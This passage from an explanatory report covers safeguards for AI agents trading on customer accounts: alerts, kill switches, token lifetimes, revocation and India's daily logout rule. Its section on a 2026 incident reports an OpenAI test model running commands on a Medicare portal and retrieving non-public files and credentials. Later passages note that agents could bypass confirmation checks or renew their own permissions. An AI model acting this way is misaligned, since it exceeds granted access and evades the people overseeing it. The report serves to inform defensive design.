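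A platform could apply a similar rule to an AI agent. Suppose a customer has the platform limit her agent to one $100 purchase of a stock per day. If a fault makes the agent repeat the purchase every minute, the platform blocks the second order. Without the limit, 45 purchases would cost her $4,500.

The alert then has to reach someone responsible for it. Knight's 97 emails went to a group, where each person can assume that someone else is dealing with the problem. It is safer to alert one named person on duty, and then a second if the first doesn't respond within a couple of minutes.

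Someone needs the authority to halt trading without asking the trader or the manager whose profits depend on it. But at Knight's pace, the system would have made about 178,000 trades before even someone who responded in two minutes could halt it. For fast systems, software should stop the orders and leave that person to decide when to restart them.

Staff also need to test the halt, because otherwise they can't be sure that it works or that they know how to use it. Tests carry some risk too. In October 2011 Knight ran a disaster recovery test over a weekend, and it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks was mistakenly still using the test data to generate prices on Monday.

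After that loss, Knight changed the system involved and added a check of the test data to its recovery procedure. According to the SEC, it did not broadly consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders, and ten months later one of them did.

### Warnings that people ignore

An alert can fail even when it reaches the right person. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London-based securities firm meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but entered that figure as the number of units instead of the value, which created an order for $444 billion.

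A pop-up then showed the trader 711 warnings in a single list, according to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, 2024). Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. Some warnings were hard blocks, which the trader could not override. The others were soft blocks, and the trader overrode them all without noticing the mistake. A second pop-up showed the total value of the basket, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood also describes, but the order still went ahead.

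Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the order, and the remaining $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, the FCA reported. Two hard blocks accounted for $248 billion of the amount stopped. The algorithm was spreading its sales over the rest of the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion, less than 1% of what it received, when the trader cancelled the order. The slower pace gave the trader time that Knight's staff did not have.

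The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million, and the PRA, the UK's banking supervisor, fined it a further £33.9 million in its *Final Notice* (2024). Both penalties also covered wider failures in the firm's controls.

Citigroup's case is good evidence that people can miss a serious warning in a long list, and that hard blocks work better than warnings a hurried person can dismiss. It is weaker evidence of alert fatigue, in which people gradually stop responding because most alerts are unimportant. Knight's staff, who generally didn't read the automatic emails, may be a closer example. Neither case shows how many alerts a person can handle.

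Suppose a platform receives 50,000 orders a day from AI agents, and ten are serious errors. A rule flags all ten, but also 1% of the normal orders. Staff then get about 510 alerts a day, of which about 500 are false alarms. At three minutes per alert, checking them takes more than 25 hours of work a day.

If a narrower rule flags only 0.1% of normal orders, staff get about 60 alerts, which take three hours to check, but it may miss some of the ten errors. A platform can reduce this problem by using hard limits to block clear violations, such as a second purchase when the customer allowed only one, and sending staff only the cases that need judgement.

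### Records that nobody checked for weeks

In 2026, an OpenAI agent's unauthorised actions went unnoticed for far longer than 45 minutes. On 18 June, US time, the company was testing an internal model without the full safeguards of its public products and had asked it to research government spending on skin medicines in Victoria, Australia.

The model had difficulty finding the figures. It then found a way to run commands on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed patients' records.

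OpenAI had kept records of the model's activity, but it found the breach only when it reviewed earlier runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the review covered "billions" of runs, and OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare access by 12 August, 55 days after it happened.

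OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff for urgent review. This suggests that in June the company had the record but no effective alert based on it.

The Australian government missed the breach too. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why the government's systems had not detected it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at an October parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have been discovered if the company had not emailed the agency that runs the portal.

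OpenAI sent that email on 10 September to an address for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff didn't see it until almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. Like Knight's 97 emails, it was an accurate warning that nobody was responsible for reading immediately.

Searching old records is also expensive. By October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. First findings can be wrong too. The September email said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys, but OpenAI's public statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

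Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm for unauthorised internet use. He said this had let the company notify New South Wales of another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

### What Knight's records achieved

Knight's records helped investigators reconstruct what had happened, but they did not limit its losses. The SEC could trace 4 million trades to 212 parent orders, link the 97 emails to the missed server, and establish that the attempted repair had made the fault worse. It also found that Knight had wrongly marked many of its short sales as sales of shares it owned, so investigators could not have relied on those labels alone.

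The findings led to a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the market access rule (SEC, 2013). Knight also had to pay for an independent consultant to review how it developed and installed software, linked capital limits to its orders, and responded to incidents. Knight had to carry out the consultant's recommendations, or alternatives the consultant accepted, and the consultant then had to return to check that the changes worked.

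## B2Trader's agent connection: fixed lifetime, inactivity timeout and revocation

Knight's staff saw the unwanted positions at the opening but took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. A customer who connects an AI agent to B2Trader, the trading platform that B2Broker supplies to brokers, may also be unable to stop it immediately. If she withdraws the agent's permission, an access token it already holds keeps working until it expires. The full-access connection lets the agent place, cancel and close orders without confirmation, although B2Trader's built-in AI chat asks the customer to confirm each trade.

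### Two ways to stop the agent

B2Broker gives customers two controls:

1. The customer can disconnect B2Trader in the AI application, so the agent stops sending requests.
2. She can withdraw her consent on the broker's account page, so the agent can't obtain a new token.

B2Broker advises using both, because it has no "kill switch" that cancels a token already in use.

Disconnecting works if the AI application is functioning normally, but it doesn't stop a thief who has copied the token to another computer. In that case, the customer can only withdraw her consent and wait for the token to expire. B2Broker's safety page describes the tokens as short-lived but gives no duration, so she can't tell whether the wait is one minute or one hour.

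An agent can do a lot of damage in the short wait before its access ends. At one order per second, it could place 300 orders in five minutes. Ending its access stops only new requests, so orders already in the market may stay open.

### Why a token can outlast the customer's consent

A token that keeps working after revocation is usually self-contained. The authorization server writes the account, permissions and expiry time into the token and digitally signs it. When the agent sends a request, the broker's trading server checks the signature and compares the expiry time with its own clock. It doesn't contact the authorization server, so it accepts the token until it expires, even if the customer has withdrawn her consent.

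B2Broker's description fits this design. tastytrade, a broker, uses signed access tokens of this kind, which are valid for 15 minutes, according to its *OAuth2 authentication*.

A platform can instead issue a random string that contains no information and look it up in a central record on every request. If the customer withdraws her consent, the platform deletes the entry and the agent's next request fails.

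One disadvantage is the number of lookups. An agent that checks a price every second would cause 43,200 of them in 12 hours, whereas self-contained tokens with a five-minute life would need only 144 renewals. Also, if the central record failed, the platform would have to refuse every agent's requests or accept them unchecked.

Platforms can combine the two methods. For example, a trading server could check only the signature for price requests but look up the token for every order. Revocation would then stop new trades immediately, with far fewer lookups than checking every request. The server could also keep a list of recently revoked tokens. If tokens last five minutes, it can remove each one after five minutes, so the list stays short. In an emergency, the platform could replace its signing key, but this would cut off every customer's agent at once.

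A platform should keep complete tokens out of its audit log, because anyone who reads the log could use them to trade until the tokens expire. Model Context Protocol warns that attackers can steal tokens that a server has logged. The platform can still link each order to its token by recording a hash of the token.

### The rule for two timers

A session with both a fixed lifetime and an inactivity timeout ends at the earlier of two times:

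session end = min(start + fixed lifetime, last activity + inactivity limit)

*Session Management*, part of the digital identity guidelines from the US standards institute NIST, calls the fixed lifetime an "overall timeout". It requires a system to end the session when either the overall timeout or the inactivity timeout expires.

Suppose a customer authorises an agent at 09:00, with a fixed lifetime of 12 hours and an inactivity limit of 30 minutes. Every request from the agent counts as activity. The session can't continue past 21:00, but it may end earlier:

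| What happens | Inactivity timer runs out | Session ends |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops at 10:10 | 10:40 | 10:40 |
| The agent checks a price every five minutes | Never, because each request resets it | 21:00 |
| A thief takes the credential at 10:00 and stays active | Never, because each request resets it | 21:00 |

The thief has 11 hours of access. One price check every 29 minutes, or 23 in total, would keep the session open until 21:00. If the real agent is still running in the same session, its requests also reset the inactivity timer, so the thief could do nothing until 20:55 and then send a single order.

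Only the fixed lifetime limits this kind of theft. If a thief is equally likely to take the credential at any point in the session, the average time left is half the lifetime, or six hours in this example. A four-hour lifetime would reduce the average to two hours, but the customer would have to log in three times to cover the same 12 hours.

### Adding short access tokens and revocation

Suppose that each access token lasts five minutes and the agent's software uses a refresh token to obtain the next one. If the customer withdraws her consent at 10:20, the agent can't obtain another access token after that, so its access ends by 10:25. If it obtained its last token at 10:17, its access ends at 10:22. Over many such cases, the average delay would be two and a half minutes.

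The choice of token lifetime sets the longest possible delay:

| Access token lifetime | Access ends no later than | Tokens needed for a 12-hour session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10:21 | 720 |
| 5 minutes | 10:25 | 144 |
| 15 minutes | 10:35 | 48 |
| 12 hours | 21:00 | 1 |

Shorter-lived tokens make the agent more dependent on the authorization server. A two-minute outage would interrupt every agent on the platform if tokens lasted one minute, but most agents with 15-minute tokens wouldn't need to renew during the outage.

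Short tokens also complicate the two timers. A five-minute token issued at 20:58 would normally work until 21:03, so the server has to give the last token a shorter life to enforce the 21:00 limit exactly.

The inactivity timer is harder to implement correctly. The authorization server handles renewals but doesn't receive the agent's price checks and orders, so if it runs the timer, it may count each renewal as activity. tastytrade tells developers that their software can renew access tokens on a schedule or just before they expire. Software that follows a schedule could keep renewing after the agent has finished its work. In the first example, the agent that stopped at 10:10 would then keep its access until 21:00, as long as the application stayed open.

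### Whose activity counts

Inactivity timeouts protect people who leave a screen without logging out. NIST says the purpose of a new login is to confirm that the person is still there. Someone who walks away stops clicking, so the timer runs out. But an agent that checks prices every five minutes never reaches a 30-minute limit, even if the customer is asleep or has forgotten about it.

NIST recognises that software can keep its access after the user has left. It tells services not to treat an access token alone as evidence that the user is present.

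The timeout can still close abandoned connections. A customer who tries an agent for one afternoon may leave a working credential on her laptop for months. An inactivity limit of one or two weeks would disable it without interrupting agents in regular use.

A platform could instead let only the customer's own activity reset the inactivity timeout. If she last opens the broker's app at 09:40, the session ends at 10:10, and the thief who took the credential at 10:00 has ten minutes instead of 11 hours. But the real agent also loses access at 10:10, so this doesn't suit a customer who wants it to watch prices while she works.

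A longer limit, such as requiring her to open the app every four hours, would be more practical. The platform could also end the agent's permission to trade but let it keep reading prices and positions. Model Context Protocol's authorization rules support this, because an agent can start with limited permissions and request more when a task requires them. More simply, a B2Trader customer can leave the read-only connection in place and connect the separate full-access one only when she wants the agent to trade.

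Counting her activity works only if the platform can tell her apart from the agent. An agent that controls her browser could open the broker's website and reset the timer. A fingerprint check is better evidence that she is there, but NIST warns that people look for workarounds when they have to keep presenting their credentials.

Even a new login may not involve the customer. Many services use a separate login provider, and if her browser is still logged in to that provider after the broker's session ends, the provider could approve a new session without asking her for anything. NIST makes the service that holds the account responsible for deciding whether the user has logged in recently enough.

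### How refresh tokens undo short access tokens

Until 11 February 2026, software could connect to tastytrade with session tokens that lasted 24 hours. tastytrade replaced these with 15-minute access tokens, which it says give an attacker "a very small window". But the refresh tokens used to obtain them never expire. According to tastytrade's *Agent Quickstart*, software can't extend an access token, but it can repeatedly exchange the same refresh token for new access tokens.

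How long a thief has access therefore depends on which credential they copy. An access token gives them at most 15 minutes. A refresh token can be exchanged for new access tokens only with the client secret, which is a password for the software. A thief with both can keep obtaining access tokens until the customer notices and deletes the permission on tastytrade's website. Under the old system, a stolen session token would have given the thief one day.

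Both credentials are often stored together. tastytrade's *MCP Server* tells customers to put them in the AI application's configuration file or in the computer's settings. Anyone who copies that file gets everything needed for an exchange. The server sends the credentials only to recognised tastytrade addresses, but it can't stop another program from reading the file.

MCP's requirement to replace refresh tokens doesn't cover this arrangement. It applies to software that can't store a secret securely, while tastytrade gives each application a client secret. Also, tastytrade's server runs on the customer's computer, and under MCP, local servers of this type are supposed to take credentials from the computer's settings instead of following its authorization rules.

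Long-lived refresh tokens let an agent run for months without the customer having to log in again. The Model Context Protocol documentation describes a request for one as a sign of the software's "desire for long-lived access". The service doesn't need these tokens, so a broker can refuse the request or limit the token's life, and the agent can still trade after a normal login.

A platform can also keep agents from running commands that manage credentials. Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, lets agents use 152 commands from its command-line program through a local MCP server. The server excludes the commands that switch or reset the stored login details, so a person has to run those directly.

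### Replacing refresh tokens and limiting their total life

Rotation means that the authorization server issues a new refresh token at every renewal and rejects the old one. This can reveal a theft. In the 09:00 example, with five-minute access tokens, it could work as follows:

1. At 10:00 a thief copies the agent's refresh token and uses it. The server gives the thief an access token and a new refresh token.
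2. By 10:05 the real agent's access token expires, so its software sends the old refresh token.
3. The server detects that someone has used the same refresh token twice. It can't tell which user is the thief, so it cancels the whole series of tokens.
4. The thief's last access token expires by 10:10.

The real agent also loses its access, and the customer has to log in again. This is inconvenient, but it may be her first sign that something is wrong.

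Rotation reveals the theft only when both copies of the token are used. If the customer's laptop is closed, the thief can keep renewing without a conflict. A lost connection can also cause a false alarm. If the server issues a new refresh token but the reply never reaches the agent, the agent will try the old one again. Some servers avoid this by accepting the old token for a few more seconds, but a thief can also use it during that time.

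A cap on total life limits the whole series of refresh tokens. The server keeps the time of the original login and refuses every renewal after 21:00, however many times it has replaced the token. The table shows how long the thief's access could last if the customer doesn't revoke it:

| Protection | Real agent running | Real agent switched off |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | No limit |
| Cap only | 21:00 | 21:00 |
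| Rotation only | About 10:10 | No limit until the agent returns |
| Rotation and cap | About 10:10 | 21:00 at the latest |

Rotation usually gives the faster response, while the cap works even if nobody notices the theft.

### What the standards require

NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* sets session limits for three levels of login security. At level 1, a password is enough. Level 2 requires two factors, such as a password and a code from a device. Level 3 requires a cryptographic key that cannot leave the user's device, together with a password or another way to unlock the key.

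The European Union has a shorter inactivity limit for online payment accounts. Under the European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2018/389, a logged-in customer can be inactive for at most five minutes.

| Rule | Fixed lifetime | Inactivity limit |
|---|---|---|
| NIST level 1 | 30 days, recommended | Optional |
| NIST level 2 | 24 hours, recommended | 1 hour, recommended |
| NIST level 3 | 12 hours, required | 15 minutes, recommended |
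| EU payment accounts | No figure in the same provision | 5 minutes, required |
| MCP authorization | No figure | No figure |

At NIST levels 1 and 2, a service must set some fixed lifetime, but the number of days or hours is only a recommendation.

The worked example's 12-hour lifetime and 30-minute inactivity timeout come from an earlier version of the NIST guidelines, which OpenID Foundation Japan hosts. That version required both limits at level 2. NIST published the current version in July 2025 and withdrew the preceding draft, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2024), on 1 August 2025. The new level 2 limits are twice as long and no longer compulsory.

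NIST and the EU wrote these session limits for people who log in. NIST's guidelines are for US government services, although private companies can adopt them, and the EU rule covers payment accounts, not orders to buy shares. Neither sets a legal limit for an AI agent at a US broker. India's rules address automated retail trading more directly and require a daily logout.

The EU rule refers to activity by the payer, so if a broker applied it to an agent and counted only the customer's actions, the agent would lose access five minutes after her last action. The EU regulation has separate limits for licensed services that read payment accounts on a customer's behalf. They can fetch data up to four times a day without a request from her, and she generally has to authenticate again after 180 days. This is a closer model for a read-only agent, but an agent that can trade probably needs a shorter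 limit.

MCP's authorization rules are for software that acts for a user, including AI agents. They recommend short-lived access tokens but don't specify a lifetime, so each broker chooses how long an agent can trade. The rules are built on OAuth, a general standard for giving applications limited access to accounts. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that traditional OAuth systems often assume fairly short interactions, while an agent's task may continue for much longer.

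### cTrader ties the token to the customer's session

cTrader, the trading platform made by Spotware, connects an agent's permission to the customer's own login. To use its hosted MCP server, she logs in to cTrader Web, the browser version of the platform, and copies a token from the settings. cTrader issues a separate token for each trading account, so a stolen token doesn't give access to her other accounts.

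The connection requires an active cTrader Web session. If the session expires, customers must log in again and update the token in the AI application, according to cTrader's *FAQ*. Unlike tastytrade's refresh token, this requires the customer to return to the platform.

How often the customer has to return depends on the session's length and whether the agent's requests keep it active. cTrader's setup instructions give no duration. If the agent's requests reset the inactivity timer, the session could last much longer than she expects. If they don't, the agent could lose access while managing a position.

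Setup creates another risk because cTrader tells the customer to paste the configuration, including the token, into her AI agent, which then sets up the connection. The token may remain in the conversation history. The risk is smaller because the token is tied to the web session, so an old conversation should contain only an expired token, whereas a permanent refresh token would still work.

cTrader also has a local server that depends on a logged-in desktop application. Customers can set this server to require confirmation for each trade.

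### tastytrade ties a token to one order

A session lets an agent send many orders with one broad permission granted at the start. Surapani and colleagues argue that a system should instead decide whether to allow each action when the agent attempts it. tastytrade's confirmation token is a narrow version of this idea.

Suppose an agent wants to sell 20 ROAR shares through tastytrade's MCP server. It first submits the order as a trial run. The server checks the order and returns a token that contains or refers to a hash of the order's details and destination. The agent then has 60 seconds to submit the real order with that token. If it changes the quantity to 200, the hash no longer matches and the server refuses the order. Each token works once, so the agent needs another trial run to submit the order again.

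The token proves that the order is unchanged, but not that a person approved it. If the agent misunderstood "sell 10%" and tested an order for 200 shares, it could get a token and sell all 200.

tastytrade's announcement could give customers a different impression. tastytrade says there that "the account owner must confirm every trade". But the disclosures for the same server make customers responsible for "automated or unattended trading", which would be impossible if a person really had to confirm each order. AI applications can ask for permission before they use a tool, but a customer may be able to turn off those requests.

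The token also covers only five tools, which place or change orders. Two tools that cancel orders work immediately, without a trial run, so an agent could cancel an order meant to limit a loss.

An agent may be able to avoid the check. The confirmation step is part of the server on the customer's computer, not the broker's main trading system. The sample order in tastytrade's quickstart guide goes directly to the trading system with an ordinary access token and no confirmation token. An agent that can read the configuration file and run commands could send orders the same way. The check is therefore most useful against accidental changes by an agent that uses only the tools it was given.

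Approval outside the agent is stronger evidence of the customer's decision. Base's *Approval Mode* describes a connection to Base, a blockchain network, in which every transaction produces a web link. The user opens the link and approves the transaction in her own account, while the agent repeatedly checks whether she has approved it. This works as long as the agent can't approve the transaction itself by controlling her browser.

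The IETF draft *OASNT* (2026), which is not an adopted internet standard, describes a token that would link an action to the text shown to the person approving it. The token would contain a hash of the action, a hash of the text, an expiry time and a number that limits the token to one use. For the ROAR sale, a broker could keep the token and the text with the order ticket. If the customer later complained, the broker could show that the approval screen said "sell 200 shares", although she might have approved the sale without reading the screen.

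## India's daily logout rule for automated retail trading

India requires brokers to end every session of a customer's trading software before the next trading day begins. The rule is part of a framework for retail algorithmic trading, in which a program sends orders for an individual investor. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's securities regulator, introduced the framework on 4 February 2025 in a circular titled *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading*. The circular doesn't include the logout rule, which appears in the detailed standards that the National Stock Exchange of India (NSE) issued on 5 May.

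SEBI first planned to start the framework on 1 August 2025, but the exchanges published the operating details only on 22 July. Brokers and software vendors asked for more time, and SEBI moved the date to 1 October. On 30 September, SEBI (2025) reported that most brokers still needed to change their systems, and gave those that weren't ready until 1 April 2026. The framework has applied to every broker since then.

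### What brokers have to enforce

The rules cover software that connects to a broker through an application programming interface (API). Their main requirements are:

- Every automated order carries an identifier from the exchange.
- The customer logs in with two factors.
- Orders come from a fixed internet address, or static IP, that the broker has approved in advance. The customer can normally change it only once a week.
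- A customer's own program can send up to ten orders a second on each exchange without registration. The broker rejects anything faster unless the customer has registered the program.
- The exchange can halt all orders that carry a particular program's identifier.
- The broker logs out all API sessions before the next trading day.

Orders must also remain traceable for at least five years, according to *NSE’s New Retail Algo Trading Rules*, a summary by the Indian broker Kotak Neo. The US minimum for order tickets is three years.

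At ten orders a second, a faulty agent could send 600 orders in a minute, though that is slow compared with Knight Capital's 1,500 trades a second. The broker Zerodha also sets a limit of 3,000 orders a day, which it raises for customers who need more, according to its *A comprehensive overview of NSE’s circular on the new retail algo trading* (2025). An agent at full speed would reach that limit in five minutes.

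According to NSE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, automated market orders, which trade at whatever price is available, are also prohibited. An agent must therefore set the worst price it will accept. This prevents a sale at an extremely low price, but the order may not trade if the market falls quickly.

### What the identifiers show

An order on the NSE carries a 13-digit code for the route it took. NSE's *Corrigendum to “Safer participation of Retail investors in Algorithmic trading”* (2025) lists the codes, including these three:

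| Route | First 12 digits | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Customer enters the order by hand on the broker's website | 111111111111 | 1, or another code for a non-algorithmic order |
| Customer enters the order by hand in the broker's mobile app | 333333333333 | 1, or another code for a non-algorithmic order |
| Customer's software sends the order through the API | 444444444444 | 0, 2 or 4, all of which mean an algorithmic order |

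US order tickets don't have to show that software placed an order. In India, suppose an agent connected to a broker's API sold 200 shares when the customer had asked it to sell 20. The order's code would show that the order came from her software rather than her phone, but it wouldn't include her instruction to sell 20.

The code depends on how the order was sent, not on who made the decision. The NSE treats every order that arrives through a customer's API as algorithmic, even if the customer chose the trade herself. Conversely, if an agent controlled her browser and filled in the order form, the order would be wrongly coded as manual. The NSE rejects an order whose code ends in 9, an unassigned digit, but it can't detect a false code that looks valid.

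Each order also carries an identifier for the program that generated it. Registered programs have their own identifiers, while unregistered programs share a generic one. Most retail agents would probably stay below ten orders a second and use the generic identifier, so the exchange couldn't tell a customer's AI agent from a simple script. The broker could narrow down which program placed an order, because each customer can use only one API key for unregistered programs.

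This also limits the exchange's power to halt a program. Blocking the generic identifier would stop every unregistered program in the country. To stop one customer's faulty agent, the broker would have to disable that customer's key or account.

### The wording of the logout

Under the NSE's circular, brokers must log out all API sessions "every day before the start of the next trading day". A user quoted this sentence in Shrinath's *API access token generation*, a thread on the broker Dhan's forum. One reply said that access tokens would now last 24 hours, but another user pointed out that the sentence doesn't mention 24 hours.

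A 24-hour limit on sessions would not satisfy the rule by itself. If a customer logs in at 3 p.m. on Monday and receives a 24-hour token, it would work until 3 p.m. on Tuesday, well after Tuesday's trading had begun. The broker therefore also has to end the session on Tuesday morning. The logout happens at a set point in the day, regardless of when the session started or how active the agent has been.

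The wording is less clear about weekends. "Every day" suggests a logout on Saturday, but a session that ran from Friday until early Monday would still end before the next trading day. The agent couldn't trade on the exchange over that weekend, but it might be able to read the account.

The logout also makes the audit trail more useful. If an automated order arrives at 11 a.m. on Tuesday, its session must have started after the logout before Tuesday's trading, so an investigator can look for a recent login and check its time and internet address. At a broker where refresh tokens never expire, the last login could have been years earlier. *NSE Releases Implementation Standards for Retail Participation in Algorithmic Trading*, an analysis by Finsec Law Advisors, describes the logout and address rules as intended to improve traceability and security.

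### How the rules fit AI agents

SEBI wrote the framework for algorithmic orders, which it defines as those "generated using automated execution logic". Its circular does not mention AI agents, but the NSE counts all orders sent through a customer's API as algorithmic, including those an agent sends.

Other parts of SEBI's rules fit AI agents less well. SEBI classes algorithms as "black box" if the user can't see or reproduce their logic. A company that offers one must register as a research analyst, keep a research report on the algorithm, and register the algorithm again whenever its logic changes. An agent built on a language model seems to belong in this category, but its behaviour can change when an AI company updates the model, and the firm that offers the agent may not know exactly what changed.

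The fixed IP address rule causes a more immediate problem for agents that run in the cloud. Their requests may come from an AI company's servers, which many customers share, but Indian customers can share an IP address only with family. A customer could run the agent on her own computer, or the provider could register with the exchange and work through the broker.

Zerodha announced Kite MCP, a connection for AI assistants, on 20 May 2025, 15 days after the NSE published its standards (Zerodha, 2025). Zerodha's product page advertises "read-only access", but a support page makes an exception for Good Till Triggered (GTT) orders, and *Introducing Kite MCP* says that the assistant can create them. A GTT order waits until the price reaches a level the customer has chosen. An assistant can therefore arrange a future trade but can't place an ordinary order.

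The customer logs in on Zerodha's own screen with two-factor authentication, so the assistant doesn't receive her password. Because the NSE's wording covers all API sessions, she should expect to log in again each trading day.

A customer who wants an agent to place ordinary orders can connect it to Zerodha's standard API and follow the rules for her own software. In an unanswered comment on Zerodha's summary of the rules, a reader asked how to connect an agent built with LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, and whether an MCP server had to meet any requirements.

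### The 3Commas leak

A 2022 leak of trading keys is a useful case for comparing these requirements. 3Commas ran trading bots for cryptocurrency investors. A customer created an API key at an exchange such as Binance and gave it to 3Commas, whose bots used it to trade in her account.

By December, customers were reporting unauthorised trades on Binance, KuCoin and Coinbase. On 11 December 3Commas blamed "false rumors" and fake screenshots, according to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site. On 28 December an anonymous Twitter user published a set of keys, and the company's chief executive, Yuriy Sorokin, confirmed that the data was real. 3Commas then asked the exchanges to revoke all keys connected to its service, according to Unchained's *3Commas confirms API leak, says no proof of an inside job*.

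Reports differ on how many keys the user published. SiliconANGLE's *Crypto trading service 3Commas confirms massive API key leak from hack* (2022) gives 100,000. ForkLog reported that the attackers had about 100,000 keys and had published 10,000 of them. International Business Times reported that a user claimed to hold around 100,000 and planned to publish them eventually. Most likely, 100,000 was the total the leaker claimed and 10,000 was the first batch.

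The total losses are also unclear, according to Blockworks' *Crypto Trading Bot Platform 3Commas Rocked By Critical API Leak*. SiliconANGLE reported that a group of traders claimed about $22 million. Blockworks reported that ZachXBT, a pseudonymous researcher who traces cryptocurrency transactions, had confirmed 44 cases totaling $14.8 million, an average of about $336,000.

Binance and 3Commas refused to reimburse one user, saying nobody could verify that a thief had taken the key. A record of the internet address behind each order might have helped, since orders from an unfamiliar address would have supported the user's claim of theft.

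### Which requirement would have helped most

If a thief had copied keys from a similar service under the Indian rules, each requirement would have had a different effect:

| Requirement | Effect on a thief with a copied key |
|---|---|
| Fixed internet address | The broker rejects the first order from any other address |
| Two-factor login | The thief can't start a new session with the key alone |
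| Daily logout | A session the thief has copied ends before the next trading day |
| Ten orders a second | The thief has to trade more slowly |
| Order identifier | Investigators can find the automated orders afterwards |

The fixed IP address requirement would probably have helped most, because it takes effect before the first bad trade. Some brokers apply it strictly. Kotak Neo's *Static IP Whitelisting for Retail Algo Trading* says the order and the login behind it must both come from the approved address. Angel One accepts API orders only from the customer's registered primary address.

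A daily logout would still have given the thief up to a day to trade, and a program can do a lot of damage in an hour. But the stolen sessions would have expired even if nobody had discovered or admitted the theft. 3Commas said it had been removing access since 19 November, but it didn't request that all the keys be revoked until 39 days later. A session copied on the first of those days would have expired by the second, but a thief who still had access to the company's database could have copied new sessions every day. Cryptocurrency exchanges also trade around the clock, so the logout would need a fixed hour.

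The address check doesn't stop a thief who sends orders from the approved computer, whether by taking over the bot service's servers or by installing malicious software on a customer's laptop. It also doesn't stop prompt injection, because an agent that follows hidden instructions still uses its normal connection.

The NSE has a stronger safeguard for companies that sell trading programs: they must run the programs on the broker's servers, and orders must originate there. An outside service like 3Commas would then have much less reason to hold thousands of customers' keys. Customers who write their own programs are exempt and run them from their own fixed IP address.

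### Objections from traders and brokers

Many of the complaints are about the fixed IP address. Home internet connections often have changing addresses, and a permanent one can cost extra. One Zerodha customer was willing to pay but couldn't find a provider because one company required a registered business name and another didn't serve the area. A second customer said renting a cloud computer just to get an address was "overkill" for a small trader.

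Zerodha replied that customers need a fixed IP address only to place orders, not to read data, and that family members can share one. If the connection fails, the customer can use a registered backup address or trade by hand in the app. Zerodha also cut its monthly fee for API market data from 2,000 rupees to 500 because the new rules had reduced its regulatory risk. The lower fee helps with the cost, but customers still have to find a provider.

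Others objected to revealing their strategies when they register a fast program. Zerodha answered that institutions already do this and that the NSE must keep the information confidential.

The logout caused a different problem at Dhan, which had let customers choose tokens lasting 24 hours, seven days or 30 days. In *Doubt`s related to new changes in api access window*, a trader complained that updating the credentials every morning "defeats the purpose of automation". Under Dhan's *Update for API Traders*, another said a server that used to run unattended now needed a person to enter a code.

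In Shrinath's thread, a user said that other brokers had long required daily tokens and that Dhan had been "the odd one out". A reply in akshay_thakker's *Zerodha logs out of the website everytime I generate the access token* says that exchange and SEBI rules require all trading accounts, not just automated ones, to be logged out every morning. Dhan also added a login method for API users that combines an API key and secret with a one-time code, according to its *Guidelines on Algorithmic Trading for Retail Traders*.

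Indian share trading stops overnight, so a morning logout doesn't interrupt a strategy if the next login works. But a failed login can be expensive. Suppose an agent has instructions to sell 200 shares if the price falls to 1,000 rupees, but the customer is on a flight and misses the morning login. If the price is 950 rupees by the time she lands, the delay has cost her 10,000 rupees. She could have sold the shares through the broker's app only if she had been online.

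### When software renews the login

Traders who don't want to log in every morning can have software do it. One user in Shrinath's thread had automated the daily token renewal so long ago that he had forgotten about it. His agent's permission still expired every day, but the software renewed it without him deciding each time.

Software can automate the login because many one-time codes are calculated from a secret and the current time. The broker gives this secret to the customer's authenticator app when she sets up two-factor login, and each code the app calculates is valid for a short period. Any other program with the secret can calculate the same codes. If that program also has her password, it can submit both correct factors, and the broker can't easily tell that she didn't log in herself.

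A login by software shows only that the credentials still work and the program is running. It doesn't show, as a person's login would, that someone with the credentials was present and chose to continue. The program can keep renewing the session even if the customer has lost interest in the agent, is in hospital or has died.

Storing the secret also weakens the protection against theft, because anyone who copies a file containing the secret, the password and the API key can log in every day. In the 3Commas case, customers who had given the service everything it needed for automatic logins could have lost all of it in the same leak, which would have left the fixed address as the main remaining barrier.

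An AI agent adds another risk if it can read that file, because it could renew its own permission.

Daily expiry still has some value when renewal is automatic. A thief who has copied only a session token loses access by the next trading day. If the customer changes her password, the next automatic login fails, and the agent stops even if she has forgotten how to disconnect it.

A broker that wants a person to decide whether the agent should continue could require a fingerprint or a physical security key, which software can't copy as easily as a stored secret. It could also show the customer what the agent did the day before and ask for approval to continue. But with roughly 250 trading days a year, many people would start to approve the request without reading it. Asking once a week, or only after unusual trading, might produce more careful answers, though the current rule would still require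 a new session every trading day.

### Measuring the effect

SEBI's two circulars give no figures for losses or complaints, so they can't show whether the framework has reduced either. A simple comparison before and after April 2026 would also be hard to interpret, because brokers introduced several requirements at about the same time. A fall in thefts could come from the fixed-address requirement rather than the logout.

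Comparing brokers would be more informative. Zerodha's customers were already used to daily logins, while Dhan's had been able to use 30-day tokens. Both brokers had to introduce fixed IP addresses, but only Dhan had to shorten its sessions so sharply. If reports of unauthorised API trades fell much further at Dhan than at Zerodha, that would be some evidence that the daily logout helps. Researchers would need the number of API customers at each broker and would have to separate thefts from complaints about failed logins, which the new rule could increase.

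## Interactive Brokers' Autonomous Trading: orders and positions that outlast the agent's access

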